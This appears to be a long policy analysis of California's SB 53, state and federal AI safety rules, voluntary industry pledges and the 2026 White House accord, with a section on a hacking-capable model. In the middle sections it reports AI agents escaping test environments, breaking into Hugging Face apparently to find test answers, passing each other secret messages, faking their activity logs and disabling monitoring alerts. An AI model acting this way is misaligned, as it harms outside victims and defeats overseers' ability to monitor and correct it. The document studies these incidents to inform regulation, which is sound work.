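The law bars companies from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrowing to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices a model misbehaving has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily reports of dangerous conduct that is legal.

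Protected employees can sue over breaches of the whistleblower rules. For other violations, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million each. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company with a very powerful model must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

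### What legislators took out

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, and pre-training duties, and extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum.

SB 53 nearly brought back audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, proposed yearly outside audits to check whether developers followed their own frameworks. These would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it does not have to hire any.

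Other changes that summer reduced what the state and the public would find out. The July draft required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, while the final law has them send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The July draft also required companies to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press summed up the new rule as "no harm, no need to report". The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day.

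ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### The break-ins

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had breached its systems. It had detected and stopped the attack but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that the intruder was its own software (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. On 20 July OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped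 its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

About 700 AI agents took part in the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models or applications that its customers use.

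In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had ever disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that the silence of other companies didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Within two months this proved correct:

- Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour reckless and found no attempt at concealment.
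- Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.
- Google confirmed a similar case in September. The Indian Express reported it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Reuters also tied OpenAI to a May incident in which its agents hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

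Nearly everything the public knows about these cases came from the companies, their victims or reporters. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it set the terms. The researchers examined activity over 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and that it had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents at most.

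### Why SB 53 did not apply

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with the July 2025 draft and with the attack on Hugging Face.

| July 2025 draft | Law as signed | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or altering or removing them | Only if this leads to death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion | The same, but with more than 50 people | Far below both thresholds |
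| Loss of control that causes death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Only if this also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack was the kind described in the second category, because models that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It fell outside that category only because it was too small. Hugging Face's losses might have been enough to qualify under the July draft's version of the third category.

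The fourth category is less clear than early reports suggested. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in this category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. According to METR's investigation, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The state would still have to show that this demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define how large an increase is material.

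Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson added that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable description of the statute, but it defends the statute poorly because the AI company's own models had attacked another company by themselves. Such an attack is close to the danger that legislators named when they passed the law, unlike an ordinary theft of customer data, which any firm can suffer.

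Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. By September he was arguing that the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and said of the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would have required companies to report some autonomous behaviour before anyone was hurt. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

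Newsom's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine the companies it covers. This requirement does not include the definition of "critical safety incident", which caused the gap, though the legislature can amend that definition as it can any statute.

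### The first year's results

The public cannot yet see how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. Even if the law had covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

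The framework requirement probably changed less than it seems to. According to the statute, the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, though some reported too little. SB 53 made those frameworks binding, which matters only if someone checks that developers comply. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the attorney general's office was still monitoring compliance in early December 2026, and it had announced no penalty under SB 53.

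The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, relying mainly on laws older than SB 53. Xinhua lists claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

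He requests fines of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. But he can also ask the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits, while the enforcement section of SB 53 provides only for fines. General laws also covered conduct that SB 53 had not described in advance. This partly supports the 2024 argument that existing law could deal with much of the problem, although here it did so four months after the attack.

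The investigation produced information that SB 53 had not. Bonta's office announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Fifteen other states had demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors can obtain documents once they know that something has gone wrong, but a reporting duty is supposed to tell them earlier.

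If SB 53 had covered the hijacked German website and the flood of malicious software packages in May, and OpenAI had discovered them promptly, its reports would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. State officials would have known that OpenAI's agents were reaching outside systems, and the company's managers would have had to describe the problem in writing to a government office, though Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing.

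A later disclosure may be a better test of the fourth category than the July attack. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI revealed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have reported this to Cal OES, but outsiders cannot tell because the reports are confidential.

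### New York and Illinois

Other states copied California's approach before they could see how it worked. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 are now law. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill than SB 53. FPF compared the two while the New York bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It lacked SB 53's whistleblower protections. New York's governor can negotiate substantial changes to a bill before signing it, so the law now in force may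 differ.

Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing technical safety standards into a statute, but it also applies to SB 53's list of incidents, which is itself a prescriptive rule. Legislators tried in 2025 to specify which failures would matter, and the first prominent failure fell outside their list less than seven months after the law took effect.

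The Carnegie report is also favourable, calling SB 53 a "critical first step" and arguing that California's experience can inform federal policy. But it adds that the state will have to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and will need more people and organisations able to test models. Its writers know the subject from both government and industry. One has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report's conclusion is cautious because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, and it has not done that if the state learns about the main event of the year from a company blog.

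### The ASSURE Act

By late August, even OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the original (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to do this on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that much of what people know about the recent losses of control came from companies' voluntary reports, and that public accountability cannot depend on their willingness to share. Her bill, AB 1, would change SB 53 in several ways:

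| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incidents | Mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophe | Also losses of control like those of summer 2026 |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
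| Outside checks | The company describes any that it uses | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | Cal OES can issue emergency orders |

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the bill's text, is the source for the lower compute threshold. That threshold matches the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The change from revenue to spending would cover a company that trains powerful models with investors' money before it has many customers.

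The largest change would be to the evaluators. OpenAI could decide which weeks METR and Redwood examined and which questions they skipped, but a company would have less control over evaluators assigned by the state. Under AB 1, developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which is when the 2026 break-ins happened. Cal OES could order a company to disclose information about an incident or, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), to suspend a model's training, use or release. That power would go well beyond process regulation.

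Bonta is a sponsor of both AB 1 and a separate bill to limit the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1 and that several OpenAI employees have spoken in favour of it. He also writes that it carries out recommendations from a recent report by Newsom's administration. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects fixes to some technical problems. The bill still has to pass both houses, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign it. A draft federal law, which nobody had formally introduced by early December, would override for three years state rules on the development of AI models.

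### Starting light

California appears to have done what supporters of a cautious start recommend. It passed a modest law, an incident exposed a gap, and less than five months after the attack legislators had a detailed proposal to close it. SB 53 made this easier because AB 1 can amend existing definitions and give more powers to an office that already receives reports, and legislators do not have to argue again about whether the state should regulate frontier models at all. The stricter bill of 2024 never became law, so Californians never benefited from the audits it would have required.

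But most of the evidence behind AB 1 reached legislators by other routes. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI chose to identify itself, reporters found more cases, and Bonta used a subpoena. If the victim had been a small firm with no security team, and OpenAI had said nothing, SB 53 would not have required anyone to tell the state. California was also lucky that the first serious incident was mild. Strengthening a law after each failure works only if the early failures are small, and nothing in SB 53 ensured that they would be.

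The July 2025 draft of SB 53 already listed losses of control that damage property, and any theft of a model's weights, as reportable incidents. Legislators narrowed both before the final vote, so the gap did not result from a lack of evidence in 2025. The shortage of evidence was a fair reason to leave out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, but not to excuse companies from reporting break-ins, because such reports provide the missing evidence. The July wording would have restricted developers no more than the final law does, and OpenAI's lawyers would at least have had to consider in May whether to report to Cal OES.

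## Industry self-governance, from the 2023 pledges to the 2026 White House accord

California's SB 53 turned some of the AI companies' own promises into legal duties, but those promises are still voluntary under US federal law. On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord that keeps them voluntary. It was the third large set of pledges in a little over three years, so it can be judged against the record of the earlier ones.

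### Why companies might go first

Developers know more about their models than any official does, and they often know it months before release. Companies also invented the safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and legislators later built the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 around such frameworks. A company can rewrite its framework in weeks, while the EU took thirteen months to ban apps that make fake nude images.

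Companies also have a lot to lose even without an AI statute. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer-crime law. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

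These pressures are real, but they weaken as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, because it cannot pay more than it has. And knowledge helps only if managers act on it. Basu adds that the New York Times reported, on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

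### Why a careful company may still cut corners

The main argument against self-governance is about competition. *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* (Han, Santos and colleagues) models AI development as a race in which companies choose each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a company down. The first company to finish wins a large prize, which it shares only if others finish at the same time.

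A much simpler version, with invented numbers, has two companies and one round. The prize is worth 100 and precautions cost 10. If both companies make the same choice, they share the prize. If only one skips precautions, it finishes first and takes the whole prize. Any company that skips precautions has a 30% chance of an accident that wipes out its winnings. The table shows one company's expected result.

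| The company's choice | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 40 | −10 |
| Skips precautions | 70 | 35 |

Each company gets more by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and get 35 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had been careful. These figures don't include the harm that accidents do to everyone else.

If the managers care about safety for its own sake, and taking precautions is worth an extra 35 to them, the top row becomes 75 and 25. Such a company takes precautions if its rival does (75 against 70) but still skips them if its rival skips them (25 against 35). Two such companies could keep a joint pledge as long as each trusted the other, but they have little reason for that trust if nobody can check what happens inside either company.

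A binding rule lowers the payoffs in the bottom row. If the original, purely commercial companies face an expected penalty of 50 for skipping precautions, that row falls to 20 and −15, and taking precautions gives the higher payoff in both columns. Any expected penalty above 45 would have this effect. But if inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 180, nearly twice the prize. A regulator that can see what companies are doing can deter violations with much smaller fines.

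By the same arithmetic, a rule is harder to justify when accidents are less likely. With an accident risk of 5% instead of 30%, two companies that both skipped precautions would get 47.5 each, more than the 40 they get from being careful. Unless accidents also did serious harm to the public, a rule would slow both companies down for little benefit. Han and colleagues found this kind of over-regulation in their simulations when they punished every company that took risks. They also found that companies that ignore safety tend to win when the race is expected to be short.

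One modelling study proposes a middle course in which companies choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and the authorities punish only signatories that break it. In the simulations this produced safe behaviour without over-regulation, but that result depends on somebody noticing breaches and punishing them. The companies' actual pledges have had no such penalty.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

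In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have employees and outside experts probe their models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

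The 2023 document presented the pledges as temporary. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

The second set of pledges came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. In the extreme case, the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is a strict limit, but each company set the level for itself.

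### How well companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

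A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But the pledges did not require them to report on compliance, so without public evidence, people outside a company could not tell whether it had kept its word. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

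The closest equivalent for the Seoul pledges is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to grade the frameworks that twelve companies had published. Scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which it would pause development, although the companies had promised something close to this in Seoul. The criteria were stricter than the pledge, so a low score does not by itself show a broken promise.

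The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has outside experts grade AI companies on safety. Its December 2025 index covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that no one has the authority to decide whether a company has kept its commitments. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. They disagreed partly over whether an "experimental" version counted as a release.

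### Why companies loosened their promises

The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened promises to pause. Three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have explained changes to their frameworks in writing.

- OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own requirements. It undertook to confirm first that the risks really had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.
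- Google DeepMind stated in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Its reason was that safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers have them.
- Anthropic went furthest. Its 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment and recast its most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

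All three explanations match the right-hand column of the table, in which precautions become pointless once a rival skips them. Outsiders cannot rule out that "our competitors made us" is a convenient excuse. Either way, the companies have told governments that their strictest promises depend on what rivals do. A rule that bound every developer would remove that justification, at least within one country.

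Not every change weakened the commitments. Anthropic's new policy also committed it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and a promise a company intends to keep may be worth more than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure. But a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and these commitments were weakened before they were tested.

### The accord of September 2026

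The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to AI, were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four steps, which Deutscher (2026) describes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*:

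1. internal controls that track a model's dangerous capabilities and its alignment, and that stop it from launching cyberattacks
2. a dedicated team to run those controls
3. an external auditor to check that the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board to review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs

The accord names no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Its strongest statement on later legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

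Several of the accord's steps were already standard practice. Deutscher notes that the leading companies already had internal controls, and that the model behind the Hugging Face attack got past one of them. The outside auditor and the board committee add more, because they give people other than the engineers a reason to ask whether a control works. The design resembles financial auditing in the United States, where listed companies also hire and pay their own auditors. But since the Enron scandal, a federal board has inspected those auditors and can bar them from the work, while AI auditors have no such overseer.

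Avani Desai makes a related complaint in a Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), which calls the deal's weak point a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question is fair. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which listed third-party audits among its obligations without stating what had to be in place first.

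### The defence

Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two of his stronger arguments were that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them, and that the companies would be "policing each other", a remark quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals do have a motive to expose one another, but they see little of each other's internal testing, and it was the victim who first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

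House Speaker Mike Johnson pointed to the difficulty of legislating. In remarks published in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (Turton, 2026), he recalled that a bipartisan House task force had spent most of 2024 on a set of principles and possible laws. He said that consensus had been "elusive" and much of that work was already obsolete, but that the accord had at least got the main companies to agree on something.

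Johnson's point is convincing for technical details, such as which tests a model must pass, but less so for the four steps he was praising. A duty to hire an auditor or form a board committee does not go out of date when models improve, so Congress could have put these steps into a statute as easily as the companies put them into a pledge.

Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, saw the meeting as the start of a process. He wanted to convene the industry and find out which "self-imposed regs" it could work within, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management. Roll Call does not report him asking for a law to follow, but the accord's sentence on codification leaves room for one. Industry-led standards can save legislators from writing rules that nobody can follow, a problem the EU faced when it set its high-risk duties before the technical standards existed.

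Even the accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Who writes the rules

Critics objected first to the lack of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the danger. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Both objections concern the incentives shown in the payoff table.

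Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to constrain it. According to the reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of pledges, came to the White House but did not sign the accord.

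Capture could work in two opposite ways. Large companies might write demanding rules because their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, a concern Chen (2026) raises in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*. If an auditor and a safety team cost $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Or the large companies might write rules too mild to change anything, then use them to argue against any others.

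The accord looks more like the second kind. It requires little new of the signatories, since they were already doing much of it, and it doesn't bind anyone who did not sign. It would become a danger to small firms if Congress copied the text into law for every developer. Legislators could easily prevent that by exempting smaller companies, as California did when it limited most of SB 53 to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Rules that are too weak are harder to fix, because the companies that wrote them also hold most of the evidence that the rules are failing.

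### What has happened since

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action, within days, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it at once, after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On its face this request is much broader than SB 53's list of reportable incidents, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe.

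The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One working group deals with the accord, and the defence official Emil Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches. Officials said late notification "will not be tolerated", but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

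The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that by that date the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

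The accord's timetable is quick by government standards, and its dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every date by early February without a completed audit.

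### When pledges lead to law

Older industries offer some guidance. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no real punishment for members that ignored it, so a company could join for the reputation and change very little.

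Self-governance worked better in nuclear power, where it operated alongside a regulator with real powers. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, credits the institute with large improvements in safety. The utilities knew that one more accident could end the whole industry, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant that ignored the institute.

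AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear of a common disaster, but no federal agency backs the accord in the same way. The closest is the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive the public and whose chairman helps lead the task force. California's attorney general is already using a similar state law against OpenAI. To use such a law, a prosecutor has to show that a company broke a definite promise, such as to hire an external auditor by 31 December. That is harder when the promise is for "robust internal controls", which could describe almost anything.

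The earlier pledges only partly prepared the way for law. The companies' frameworks gave California and the EU a model to copy. Within months of the 2023 commitments, President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that required reports on the most powerful models. Companies had promised to keep the commitments until regulation arrived, but Congress never passed any.

The accord is not solely to blame for this year's inaction. On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have set up an AI safety board with binding standards. He said that the bill gave the board too much authority and that a federal law should also address the patchwork of state rules. He did not cite the accord. Johnson, however, described the voluntary commitments at length when reporters asked about legislation, and promised only to "further deliberate".

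Pledges seem most likely to prepare the way for law when they are specific enough to copy, when outsiders can see who keeps them, and when a legislature has already decided what it will do if they fail. The 2026 accord now has dates, which makes it more specific, but the auditors hired by its six companies report to the companies' own boards, and Congress has set no deadline for itself. Unless the companies publish the auditors' findings, legislators writing a bill in 2027 will learn little from the accord about which controls work and what they cost.

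## Claude Mythos Preview and the tools the US government lacked

Claude Mythos Preview changed how US officials talked about frontier AI before the accord and the summer's break-ins. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company declined to sell it to the public because of its skill at hacking. No attack using the model was publicly known, so officials had evidence of a serious danger before any damage. The case for waiting relies on such evidence arriving before the damage does, which makes the officials' response a good test of whether governments act once they have it.

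### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

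Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including careless ones, to reach this level soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic would put models this capable on general sale only once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

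The restriction was imperfect. Just Security cites reports that a group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models.

### How large the jump was

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so outside checks mattered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separately assessed two different skills, finding a flaw and writing an attack that exploits it.

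The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also begun to spend far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage in finding flaws may be that people need less time to check its reports.

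Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, most of all in simulated attacks that take many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole of one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

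Anthropic's warning was right about exploitation but only partly proven for discovery. An official would have struggled to establish this in April. Some early comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of the model, and on several benchmarks models scored too close to the maximum to show the difference between them. Epoch AI published its review nine days after the president signed an order.

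If progress had continued at its earlier rate, a model as good at writing attacks as Claude Mythos Preview would have appeared around November 2026. Officials who planned around that trend would have thought they had seven more months.

### Eight weeks to an order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, quickly called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested a system like the one for new drugs, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it, according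 to Lawfare.

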